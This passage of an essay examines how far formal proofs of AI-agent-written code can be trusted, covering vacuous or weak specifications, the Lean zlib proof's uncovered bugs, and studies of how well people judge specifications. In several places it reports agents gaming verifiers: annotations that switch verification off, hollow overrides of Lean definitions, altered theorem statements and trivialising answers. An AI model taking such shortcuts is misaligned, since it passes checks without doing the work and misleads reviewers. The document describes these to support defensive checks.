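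How much the tick should reassure a reviewer depends on how many faults the specification rules out. Let q be the share of an agent's changes that are faulty, and d the share of those faulty changes that the specification rejects. If every correct change passes, the share of passed changes that are still faulty is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty and the specification rejects 80% of the faulty ones. A passed check then lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%. A vacuous specification rejects none of them, so the chance stays at 10%.

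When the agent writes everything, d is smaller. Suppose half of the faults come from misreading the request, and the agent repeats its misreading in the specification. The proof will catch none of those faults, so d falls from 80% to 40%, and about 6% of the passed changes are faulty. The reviewer couldn't tell from the tick which of these situations they are in.

### What did the verifier accept?

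Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" figure mixes up three questions: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification matches what the user wanted.

In their example, an agent writes a function that should return the maximum of a list and puts a correct specification, MaxCorrect, in a separate file. The only postconditions Dafny proves are those attached to the function. If the agent forgets to attach MaxCorrect, Dafny still checks basic properties, such as whether the function finishes, but it accepts any number the function returns.

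Suppose the agent does attach MaxCorrect but defines it to require only that the result is at least zero. A function that always returns 0 passes. For the list 5, 3, 7, it returns 0 instead of 7, yet the proof is valid and refers to the specification.

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often this happens by rebuilding a 2025 research prototype that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, ten times per task. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 5.3% had a postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to something defined in the specification. On two other sets of tasks, that last figure was 2.7% and 2.3%.

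The 1.9% figure slightly understates how many programs have meaningful postconditions, because the check only looks for a name. If an agent writes "the result is twice the input" directly on the function, that postcondition is meaningful but fails the check. This limitation doesn't affect the 94.7% of programs with no postcondition, for which Dafny had proved nothing general about the answers.

The model copied the format of an example in the original prototype's prompt, and the study doesn't show that it was cheating. The function in that example has no postcondition. A small main program lists expected results, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of quality. They didn't try other prompts on the same pipeline, so they can't say how much the format contributed and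 how much the model's ability did. Most of the code was right, with 92.6% of the attempts passing HumanEval's basic tests, but the proofs added very little to what those tests had already shown.

### A stricter pipeline

Vempaty and colleagues also studied their own system, VCG, which rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. According to *VCG*, Emergence AI's account of building the system, the company added this rule because an audit found that about 27% of the components Dafny accepted would have broken it. The company had already blocked several annotations that the model used to get around the verifier, including one that switches verification off. So agents do sometimes take shortcuts, even though the HumanEval result isn't an example.

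With the rule in place, VCG wrote Rust programs for two sets of tasks. On the simpler set, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts were fully verified, and 124 of those (11.5%) failed tests the system had not seen. On LeetCode problems from a harder benchmark, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts were fully verified, and 229 of those (14.8%) failed.

The harder benchmark, *VeriContest* (2026), can also test the specifications. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), each main problem comes with an expert-reviewed specification, a suite of correct cases, and a suite of altered cases that a correct specification must reject. Vempaty and colleagues applied these checks to the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests, and only 535 passed them.

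| Fully verified programs on the harder set | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code failed the hidden tests | 229 | 14.8% |
| Code passed, but the specification failed its checks | 781 | 50.6% |
| Code and specification both passed | 535 | 34.6% |

Of all 6,870 attempts to get from a request to a verified program, 535 (7.8%) succeeded. Vempaty and colleagues compare this with a published 5.5% for GPT-5.5, but warn that the systems had different budgets for repairing their mistakes.

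About half of the verified programs worked but had a specification that was too weak or covered the wrong inputs. A reviewer wouldn't notice any harm at first. But another agent could later change the code and break it in a way the specification allows, and the code would still pass verification.

These figures have limits. A hidden test can fail because of a bug in the translation from Dafny to Rust or an error in the test itself. The study also used one model, and newer ones may write better specifications. Still, *VeriContest* found a similar weakness across ten models in May 2026. The strongest wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but an adequate specification for only 57.2%.

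A pipeline with proofs also doesn't necessarily produce better code. Emergence AI reports that VCG's Python programs had a test pass rate 14 to 16 percentage points lower than programs the same model wrote from a single prompt without verification. That comparison includes VCG's unverified fallback code, and the company suspects that the model remembered some of the benchmark answers. But it attributes most of the gap to specifications that had drifted from what the task required.

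### How a true theorem can be useless

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of a contract that is both too weak and too strict. The function swaps the case of a letter and leaves any other character alone. An AI model wrote a postcondition that required a lowercase letter to become some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q", and placed no condition on the result for any other character. The precondition excluded characters such as + and ~, which the function handles correctly. The verifier accepted the contract without an error.

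An AI model can also introduce an impossible assumption. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, cite an example from research on AI tools that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave a tool a false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem has no cases to check and Lean will accept a proof of it.

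Tolmach and Klaus also give evidence that an agent's own description of a program, like the one in Cherny's experiment, can be badly wrong. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database that runs on several machines, keeps its copies in agreement. Etcd uses a published method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the specification from the Raft paper's appendix. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Leading models' descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the real system.

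Runtime Verification sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in showing that AI still needs experts. But these examples come from other researchers' benchmarks, and Vempaty and colleagues found much the same problem in a system they had built. Tolmach and Klaus also suggest a partial remedy that takes little effort. If the description can run as a program, a fuzzer can give it and the real code the same inputs and compare the results. The reviewer then only has to look at the mismatches. This can't prove that the two are equivalent, but it could catch a description of the wrong program fairly quickly.

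### What the zlib proof left out

A good specification doesn't protect against faults in the trusted base. In early 2026, Claude wrote a version of the zlib compression library in Lean and proved theorems about it with little human guidance. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, presents the main one. (De Moura created Lean.) It amounts to this:

for all data smaller than 1 GB and every compression level, decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

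This guarantee is useful because losing data is the worst thing a compression library can do. But two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, so the theorem doesn't show that the output is smaller or in the right format. The project ran zlib's existing tests to check that the new version behaved like the old one. The theorem also covers only data that the library compressed itself, not damaged files or files made by an attacker.

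In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break the library. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing it wouldn't find out the code was verified and stop early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million runs. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code but did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover.

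One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. A 156-byte ZIP file could list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Adding 24 made the total wrap around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more into them. This is the same kind of mistake that CBMC found in Amazon's C library, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. *Lean 4.29.1 (2026-04-14)*, in the Lean Language Reference's release notes, lists a fix that turns such an overflow into an out-of-memory error.

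The other bug was in the library's code for opening ZIP archives, which nobody had proved any theorems about. The code read the size from the file's header and tried to allocate that much memory without comparing it with the size of the actual file, so a tiny file could crash the program.

Neither bug makes the theorem false, and the clean result for the rest of the code is impressive, though not entirely due to the proofs. Lean's rules prevent most memory errors even in code without theorems, and fuzzers that look for crashes do little to test whether the decompressed data is right. More worryingly, a reviewer could not have known from "zlib is verified" to look in either of the places where the bugs were.

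Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have each claim name the property and the program, and list what the proof covers, assumes and leaves out. Keles thinks this matters more now because readers could once assume that a published theorem wasn't vacuous. Proofs took so much work that researchers staked their reputations on them, and other experts examined them. AI has perhaps multiplied the amount of "verified" software by a thousand, and nobody can examine all of it that closely.

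Keles also thinks a bug report is easier for a person to check than a proof. Anyone can run the failing input and see what happens. A mistake in a definition, in the verifier or in the model of the machine can undermine the whole proof. Even proofs about machine code depend on a model of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

Some of this applies to tests as well, since a passing test suite also doesn't show what the tests checked. But a weak proof can do more harm than a weak test, because reviewers know that tests are incomplete and may stop looking when they see the word "proved".

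### Checks that cost the reviewer almost nothing

Vempaty and colleagues' check takes under 10 milliseconds to determine whether a proof refers to the specification. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for missing or trivially true postconditions and for annotations that bypass the verifier, and uses an AI reviewer to spot other tricks. Checks like these catch an empty specification without taking any of the human reviewer's time, but they don't catch a weak one, such as "the maximum is at least zero".

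Lean can also list the axioms, or statements accepted without proof, that a theorem depends on. Ordinary proofs need at most three standard ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor shows a theorem as proved even if it relies on an earlier result whose proof is unfinished. The axiom list reveals the gap, and a program can compare the list with the permitted axioms, so again the reviewer needs to read it only if the program finds one that isn't permitted.

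Some tricks don't show up in the list. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build verified programs, needs a separate check for agents that override one of Lean's standard definitions with a hollow one. The list wouldn't have exposed the zlib overflow either, because it covers the logic behind the theorem and not the runtime that executes the program. A person has to write down the assumptions that fall outside that logic. For zlib, the lines "we trust Lean's runtime" and "we have not verified the archive code" would have been enough to point a reviewer towards both bugs.

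An agent could also prove a slightly different theorem from the one the reviewer approved, for example by keeping the wording but changing the definition of a word in it. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool that guards against this. Someone puts the approved theorem in a trusted file, and the tool checks that the agent's version has the same statement and underlying definitions and uses only permitted axioms. It builds the agent's files in a sandbox so they can't alter the trusted one. The Lean manual recommends this for high-risk cases, and it groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with "malicious" ones.

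De Moura's essay claims that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is close to true when the statement is fixed and a check like this is used. Reservoir's page shows how a proof can be gamed when the agent fills in part of the statement. Suppose the task is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by supplying an answer and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The intended answers are "true" and "false", but an agent can supply the hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial.

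For the comparison, the reviewer has to read the approved statement carefully once, then do almost no further work for later changes that don't alter it. In a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one user hoped to produce the trusted file automatically from an AI's project, and another called that an "easy trap". If the approved statement comes from the agent, the comparison shows only that the agent's project matches the agent's own statement.

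### Does the specification reject wrong answers?

A weak specification is easiest to spot when it accepts an obviously wrong answer. For the list 5, 3, 7 from the earlier example, 0, 5 and 8 are all wrong answers for the maximum. "The result is at least zero" accepts all three. "The result is in the list" rejects 0 and 8 but accepts 5. "No number in the list is larger than the result" rejects 0 and 5 but accepts 8. A specification needs both of the last two conditions to reject every wrong answer.

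*VerusEval* (2026) uses this idea to grade contracts for Rust code. A good contract must accept correct results and reject both wrong results and invalid inputs. When *VerusEval* tests a contract with a wrong result, the contract must also accept the input. Otherwise an agent could get a good score with a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs.

Software can generate the wrong answers for the reviewer. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model proposes plausible ones, such as results that are off by one. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gets them by making small changes to a correct program, such as swapping plus and minus, and finding inputs for which the changed program gives a different result. The reviewer then needs to see only the wrong answers that the specification accepted. Even someone who can't read Dafny can understand "This contract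 allows 0 as the maximum of 5, 3, 7" in a few seconds.

Asking an AI model whether a specification is right would be simpler than testing it, but it is less reliable. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tried this with 527 specifications, using the same model to write and judge them. The judge accepted 49 of the 191 specifications that test cases had shown to be wrong, or about a quarter, and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed.

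The benchmarks include a correct program to compare with, which most pull requests lack. For a new feature, the only program may be the one under review. If the agent misread the request, the results it treats as correct will be wrong too, and the specification will pass because it agrees with them. The reviewer can avoid this by confirming a few examples by hand, or by writing them before the agent starts. At a minute each, five examples would take up half of the 10 minutes that the proof saved in the earlier model.

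### Planting bugs

The team can apply the same idea to the program itself by planting a bug and running the verifier again. In the multiplication example, the proof would still pass with a plus sign in place of the times sign, so the specification allows both versions. Google DeepMind's team did something similar with real bugs in old versions of Signal.

The share of planted bugs that the proof catches is an estimate of d, which determines how much a passed check should reassure the reviewer. The estimate is probably too high, because the bugs that are easy to plant, such as swapped signs and off-by-one errors, don't represent cases where the agent misunderstood what the user wanted.

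Testing a specification with planted bugs takes little computing time with an automatic verifier. At Amazon's median of 88 seconds per proof, checking 20 planted bugs would take about half an hour, or less if the checks run at the same time. The method works less well with proofs that an agent wrote out in steps. Those can break after almost any change to the code, so a failed proof doesn't show that the specification rules out the bug.

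The reviewer has to examine each planted bug that the check fails to catch. Some are harmless because the change doesn't affect what the program does, while others reveal a gap in the check. If it takes 3 minutes to tell whether a bug is harmless, three bugs take 9 minutes, nearly all of the 10 that the proof saved. A team could have an agent sort them first, but the agent might dismiss a real gap.

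*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb, 2025) describes an alternative to planting bugs one at a time. After a successful proof, the solver can report which parts of the program it needed. If it never used a line, the proof would still pass with anything in that line's place. The method works for Boogie, the verification language that Dafny relies on, and can also detect proofs that succeed because their assumptions contradict each other. Tomb says it can produce warnings without false alarms, which a busy reviewer needs. However, it can miss a weak condition on a line that the proof does use.

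### Who should write the specification?

All of these checks work better if the agent that writes the code doesn't also write the specification, because an author who never sees the code can't copy its mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on faulty programs. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of them. In the less common but more dangerous cases where a verifier would have accepted the faulty program, the model had more often copied the code's mistake into the specification than written a specification that was too weak.

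*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) goes further and has two agents independently turn the same text into Dafny, then tests whether the results match. A disagreement may mean that one agent made a mistake or that the request was ambiguous. The reviewer has to work out which, but that could be worth the time, since it is better to find an ambiguity before merging the code than after. Agreement is weaker evidence, particularly if both agents use the same model and are likely to misread a sentence in the same way. Emergence AI tried a related method, comparing several specifications for the same component and choosing one by vote, but switched it off after finding that fewer programs passed the tests with this method.

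The reviewer gets the most from a passed check if someone settled the specification before the agent started. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, argue for proofs in this situation. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), while a proof against the right specification can't miss it. They also examined six bugs that developers had fixed in real projects. In each case, a formal specification could distinguish the faulty code from the fix, and the project's own tests could not.

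The larger experiment was less decisive. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code for 189 tasks with specifications fixed in advance, and 142 of its programs passed the tests. The model then proved 29 of these correct and none wrong, and couldn't settle the other 113. The experiment therefore found no faults that the tests had missed, though stronger provers should leave fewer programs unsettled.

The Lean version of zlib shows how useful a fixed specification can be once a proof exists. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes how agents kept changing the library to make it faster, with Lean checking the proof after each change. In one benchmark, the Lean version compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 for a Rust library, although other libraries were faster still. Like the Dafny users who felt able to try riskier optimisations, the agents could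 rely on the proof check to catch mistakes, so nobody had to inspect every version in detail. The agents still needed the benchmark to know whether a change had made the library faster, because the theorem doesn't cover speed.

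## Is a specification easier to review than the code?

Proofs save a reviewer's attention only if the specification is easier to judge than the code, as the short zlib theorem is. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) argues that it is. A reviewer would read a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of agent-written code, and would never read the proof. Hickey adds that if people have to read both the specification and the code, verification only slows a team down.

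The numbers look very favourable. At 400 lines an hour, the reading speed assumed earlier, 5,000 lines take 12.5 hours. The reviewer could spend half an hour on each line of the specification and still break even. Suppose the code has n lines, the specification has m, and a line of specification takes w times as long to judge as a line of code. The specification is quicker to review only if

m × w < n.

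With Hickey's figures, reviewing the specification takes less effort than reviewing the code as long as a line of specification takes less than 200 times as much effort to review as a line of code. If the specification is half as long as the code, a line of it has to take less than twice as much. Even then, reviewing the specification instead of the code is worthwhile only if it covers what the reviewer would have looked for in the code, and if people notice mistakes in it at least as well as they do in code.

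Hickey estimates that human review would take more than 90% less attention, but has not measured this. The planned first measurement compares the length of the specification with that of the code and proof combined. This leaves out w. It also overstates the saving, because without verification there would be no proof to read. In Hickey's main example, which uses illustrative figures, a reviewer reads 15 lines of specification instead of 350 lines of code and 1,200 lines of proof. The specification is about 1% as long as the code and proof together, but about 4% as long as the code alone.

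### When the specification is much shorter

A specification can be short when it states the result and leaves out the method. That is why one line was enough for a sorting routine of any length, and access rules often work the same way. Hickey's example is a router that passes messages between programs, and its security rule amounts to this:

for every valid message b and sender p, if the router forwards b for p, then b's topic is on p's list of permitted topics.

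The code has to parse raw bytes, limit how fast each sender can send, and avoid copying data, but a reviewer can decide whether the rule is right without understanding how the code does any of this. A reviewer can also see fairly easily what the rule leaves out. A router that blocks every message satisfies the rule, so Hickey adds an automatic check that at least one message can get through. A router that wrongly blocks half of the permitted messages would still satisfy the rule and pass the check.

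The rule is longer than it looks, because the reviewer also has to read its definitions. In Hickey's example, a valid message has at least 24 bytes and starts with a fixed marker, and its topic is stored from byte 8 onwards. If the definition gave the wrong starting byte for the topic, the proof would apply to the wrong bytes. Hickey allows ten lines for definitions like these, which several specifications can share. Amazon's short test of whether an array list is valid was likewise useful because many functions could refer to it.

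Parsers, which turn raw data into something a program can use, are another good case. "Encoding a message and then parsing it gives back the same message" is one line, although like the zlib theorem it doesn't cover damaged or hostile data. Published standards can fill that gap. *Intent Formalization*, by Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research, describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the text of internet standards into precise descriptions of data formats, and another tool turns those descriptions into verified parsers. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 network formats, and the reviewer can compare each description with a standard that the agent didn't write.

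### Business rules, interfaces and integrations

Many programs contain very little method to leave out. Consider an online shop's delivery charges:

1. An order that contains only gift cards is free to deliver.
2. Any other order is free from $50 upwards. Below that, members pay $2 and everyone else pays $5.
3. Delivery to an island adds $3, except for orders of gift cards.

The code needs only a handful of lines, and a complete specification is about as long because it must include the same conditions and amounts. Reviewing the specification instead of the code therefore saves time only if each line is quicker to judge. If the agent typed $500 instead of $50, the reviewer could spot the error just as easily in either one.

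A shorter specification would miss many errors. "The charge is between $0 and $8" would still hold if the shop charged everyone $8. "A member never pays more than a non-member for the same order" is better because it would catch an agent that swapped the two prices, but it wouldn't catch a wrong threshold. Properties like these are worth proving, but someone still has to read the actual rules.

In a pilot comparing formal and informal specifications, Carew, Exton and colleagues took part of the counting rules for Irish elections from the law and used a Java program as the formal version. With rules like these, the program can almost serve as the specification.

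User interfaces have a similar problem. In Abenhaïm's project, users needed a stop button for work that continued after they closed its panel. The button should appear only when the panel is closed and the work is still running. Specifying this takes one line, but the code that decides whether to show the button is probably also one line, with the same two conditions. The request also said that the button should be small, look dangerous, sit on a third line and stop responding after one click. Each of these needs its own condition, and a formal specification would have to define "small".

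A rule for an integration can be short even when proving it requires many assumptions. Suppose a shop asks a payment provider to charge a card, and no reply arrives. "Never charge an order twice" is easy to review. To prove that the code follows this rule, the agent has to make assumptions about whether the unanswered request might have succeeded, whether the provider recognises a repeated request, and for how long. The reviewer then has to check these assumptions against the provider's documentation. The essay *The Specification Spectrum* calls this the boundary problem: verified code has to work with databases, caches and other software that nobody has verified. It also notes that an outside library can change within days and invalidate a developer's assumptions about it.

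The same essay argues, without measurements, that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program. Hickey partly agrees, and recommends replacing old code with verified code mainly for self-contained parts such as parsers, cryptography and access rules. Large systems whose parts depend heavily on each other would stay in their existing languages, with more conventional verification. The claim about the 25-line specification therefore applies only to some kinds of software, which don't include a lot of commercial code.

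### Who knows what the code should do?

Amazon's proof team could at least ask the developers about the code. Chong and colleagues explain that a developer has a mental model of why the code is correct and under what conditions, but seldom writes all of it down, so the proof team had to reconstruct that model. For the array list, the team started with a simple guess that the list's pointer points to as much memory as the list has reserved. It refined the guess over several rounds until the developers accepted the result.

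Some of what the developers know isn't in the code. Chong and colleagues give the example of a function that copies one object onto another. To run safely, it may only need both objects to exist in memory. The developers may also intend that the first object already contains meaningful data and that nothing else is using the second. Someone who studied only the function would not discover these two conditions, because it can run without them.

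With agent-written code, there may be nobody to correct the reconstruction. The person who made the request knows what result they wanted, but the agent chose most of the conditions inside the program. Another agent can explain the code later, but only by working backwards from it, as Amazon's team did. In the extreme case Ferris and Bonilla describe, the operator of the healthcare platform could not have built it alone. They also cite research suggesting that experienced developers control agents more by approving plans and validating results than by reading every line. These developers may know the plan well and still not know why a particular function is safe.

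A proof reduces this problem because the verifier also checks the contracts inside the program. A wrong one can't make a false statement about the whole program pass, unless the agent has assumed it without proof. People still need to know what they want at the program's boundary, but not inside it. The dispute over null pointers in Amazon's library was about a boundary, because other programs use the library's lists, and the code alone couldn't show which group of developers was right.

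In 2020, Reid and colleagues at Google decided to do without detailed specifications because they thought developers got too little in return for writing and updating them. That reasoning changes when an agent can do this work, and a specification that replaces hours of reading code is worth much more than one that only adds assurance. However, a person who leaves the specification to an agent also loses the thinking that writing it would have forced, and may then be badly placed to review it.

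Reid and colleagues suggest in a footnote that thorough testing produces "a specification of sorts". This could help because someone who can't state a general rule can often still say what should happen in a particular case.

### Checking a specification with examples

Lahiri builds on this idea with intent formalization, which means translating an informal request into statements that software can check. These statements vary widely in strength. Tests are the weakest. Assertions that the program checks as it runs are stronger, and contracts that a verifier proves for every input are stronger still. The strongest are specifications written in specialised languages, like the one for data formats, which are complete enough for a tool to generate the code.

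A single test can be enough to settle what a request means. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, without any number that appeared twice. An agent could write a specification for either version and prove that its code meets it. The user only has to say which of the two answers is right.

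Lahiri considers checking the specification the central difficulty, because only the user can say whether it is right. Software can help before any code exists by trying the specification on examples, as with the wrong answers for the maximum of a list. One AI-written specification described a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result always satisfied it. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but automatic checks found the gap, along with other errors that the human labelling had missed. *The Specification Spectrum* contains a similar mistake in its sample test for a sorting function, which checks only that the result is in order, so an empty list would pass.

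A tool called TiCoder involves the user in this process. It generates several candidate programs and prompts the user about inputs for which their outputs differ. If two of five candidates give one output and three give another, the user's reply rules out at least two candidates.

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), co-authored by Lahiri, tested this approach on 15 people. Each did three short Python tasks, with a different assistant for each, and had to find the correct program among an AI model's suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time with the suggestions alone and 84% of the time when they first judged two proposed tests as right or wrong. With the tests, they also reported much less mental effort and took less time on average (284 seconds instead of 328), though the time difference could be due to chance.

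In a third version, participants had to supply the expected answers themselves. They succeeded 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement. One task was to find the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out said 3. According to the study, people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it.

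*Intent Formalization* describes the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 worked in academia. The researchers also chose tests that would eliminate one or two of the four wrong programs, which a real tool can't guarantee. Most importantly, the participants could still read and run the remaining programs. The experiment therefore supports using examples to help people review code, but it doesn't show that people can do without the code.

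### How well do people judge specifications?

The most relevant experiment is less encouraging. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave AI-written postconditions to 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and a postcondition, and decided whether the postcondition was correct. Participants could assume that the code itself was correct.

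Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way, and the researchers found no evidence that experienced programmers did better. The worst result was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the incorrect postcondition required two 1s. Only 10% of participants noticed the error.

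If 10% of an agent's specifications were wrong and reviewers performed as they did in this experiment, about 7% of the specifications they accepted would still be wrong. They would also reject 28% of all specifications, and about five in six of those would be correct.

Some of the mistakes in the experiment would matter less with a verifier. Kaufman and Murali called a postcondition incorrect if it rejected a right answer. Correct code can't satisfy such a postcondition, so the proof would fail and alert the reviewer. The mistake gets through if the agent also made it in the code.

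A proof gives no such warning when a specification is too weak. Participants also rated how fully each postcondition described its function. Among the correct postconditions, those rated higher tended to be better at catching bugs, but the correlation was only 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. Kaufman and Murali infer that developers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones, but with a correlation that low, developers would often get it wrong.

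An older study, *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), found a similar bias towards approval. It tested 62 people on temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen and when. Participants judged whether a set of rules would keep a player safe and let it complete its task in a capture-the-flag game. On average, they were right 45% of the time. They did better on valid rules than on invalid ones, and those who knew formal methods were particularly prone to overconfidence. Few function contracts involve timing, but many rules for interfaces and integrations do.

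Plain-English explanations may not solve the problem. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, even accurate explanations did not significantly improve people's judgement. Explanations that left out a condition led to worse judgements than accurate ones did, and made people more confident than they were with no explanation.

*claimcheck* (2026) describes a tool that uses AI models instead to compare a formal statement with the original requirement. One model translates the formal statement into English without seeing the requirement, and another decides whether the translation and the requirement mean the same thing. The second model did slightly worse when it could also see the formal statement. The tool could spare the reviewer some reading, but only if someone has written down a requirement to compare with.

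There is less evidence about the languages that verifiers use. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports a trial with seven master's students who had six weeks' experience of Dafny. They succeeded on 85.7% of the tasks they did with an AI tool. But they were writing specifications, and the exercises included tests that passed only if the specification was correct, which reviewers rarely have. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) studies how easy agents' work is to review, but the reviewers were also AI models.

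Nobody appears to have measured whether people review an agent's work faster or more accurately from a specification than from the code. The poor results above don't show that reviewing the code works better. In the TiCoder study, people who had only the code suggestions picked the right one just 40% of the time, though that was a different task.

The comparison would not be hard to set up. *Experimental comparison of the comprehensibility of a Z specification and its implementation* (Snook and Harrison, 2004) compared how well people understood a specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and the Java program that implemented it. Researchers could adapt this to agent-written code by giving some reviewers the code and others the specification with its verification report. They could plant the same misunderstandings in both and record the time reviewers take and the mistakes they catch.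 Hickey has planned an experiment with some of these features, including a deliberately wrong clause, but it compares two specification notations rather than specifications with code.

### A 55-page specification for 189 files

Some developers have already stopped reading the code. Abenhaïm's change to 189 files relied on a specification written in ordinary language, so no verifier could prove anything about it. The agent wrote it in response to a single request that described the problem and the desired behaviour but not how to organise the code.

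The first 14 of the agent's 31 audits compared the specification with the existing code and led to about 85 corrections. During those audits, the number of files the agent expected to change grew from 110 to 160. Abenhaïm then froze the specification. The agent wrote the code and used the other 17 audits to check it against the specification. The finished change still touched 29 more files than the specification had listed.

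The specification was 55 pages long. At an assumed 45 lines a page, that is about 2,500 lines, roughly a tenth of the 23,663 lines added by the main change. So even for an interface, an informal specification can be much shorter than the code. A formal specification would probably be longer than an informal one, because it would have to include details that ordinary language leaves open. Abenhaïm only skimmed the 55 pages; reading them at 400 lines an hour would take about six hours.

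The case therefore provides little evidence about whether people can review specifications, since nobody reviewed this one closely. The specification mainly gave the agent a fixed text to check its code against. Abenhaïm judged the result by closing and reopening panels in the finished program, and the project's existing tests passed. The thirty or so later sessions without a bug are encouraging, but a bug that appears in one session out of twenty would have about a 21% chance of not appearing in thirty sessions (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

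A single success shows that a change of this size can work without anyone reading the code, but not how often the same method would fail. It also doesn't show whether the 14 rounds on the specification were necessary, because Abenhaïm didn't try the task without them. The circumstances were unusually favourable, since Abenhaïm had built both the program and the agent, knew exactly how the result should behave, and could try it out immediately. The report isn't independent, because Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent. Abenhaïm has published the specification and more than 1,500 pages of session logs, but outsiders can't repeat the work because the code is private. Abenhaïm suggests that someone else try the method on a public code base.

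## Do tests, pull requests and automatic checks still work as the place for proofs?

Amazon's specialists kept proofs next to the code, ran them alongside the tests and showed the results during review, because these were already part of developers' routine. A coding agent has no such routine that proofs must fit. It can use an unfamiliar notation, read a long manual and run a verifier hundreds of times before anyone sees the change. It mainly needs fast, precise feedback when an attempt fails. The person who approves the change needs a short, readable account of what the proof covers and what it assumes.

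### Which practices still matter, and to whom?

Chong and colleagues wrote Amazon's specifications in C so that developers wouldn't have to learn another language. Agents don't need this, since they have written millions of lines of Rocq and Lean. Reviewers still need specifications in a familiar language if they are supposed to read them. Verus suits Rust programmers fairly well, because its contracts look much like ordinary Rust and are written alongside the functions they describe.

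A specification attached to the code also applies to the code itself. *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (Crichton, 2026) contrasts this with TLA+, which can check a system's design but not whether a Rust program follows it. Crichton built a verified bitset, a compact way of storing a set of small numbers, in both Verus and Lean, writing most of the specifications by hand and using AI heavily for the proofs. This division seems sensible because people will read the specifications but probably not the proofs.

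Many developers used to give up on installing verification tools before they saw any benefit. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, a package for coding agents, installs with one command and covers TLA+, Lean and Kani. The agent models selected parts of the code, checks them and traces each counterexample back to lines of source code. Pi warns that packages like this can run code and influence the agent, and advises reading the source before installing one. Developers may therefore no longer have to set up the verifier themselves, but they still have to decide whether to trust the package.

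Clear error messages now matter more to the agent than to the person. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), about Claude Code's proof for the CertiRocq compiler, describes repairs as slow and often circular, with one fix causing the next error. One likely reason is that the agent could edit files and run the Rocq compiler but couldn't see the interactive proof state, which lists the remaining goals at each step.

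Better explanations of failure can help agents. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts diagnose failed attempts and turned the diagnoses into reusable instructions for agents. With these instructions and a formal definition of the programming language, a human-guided project completed all 164 HumanEval tasks after two targeted repairs, although it relied on an AI audit to determine which tasks were complete.

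Agents need fast checks too, though they don't get impatient. In *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends fast tests that give the same result each time, because an agent may respond to a slow or unreliable test by retrying instead of fixing the problem. Agents also run many checks. At Amazon's median of 88 seconds per proof, the 3,000 rounds in Fiducia's failed attempt would have taken about three days nonstop.

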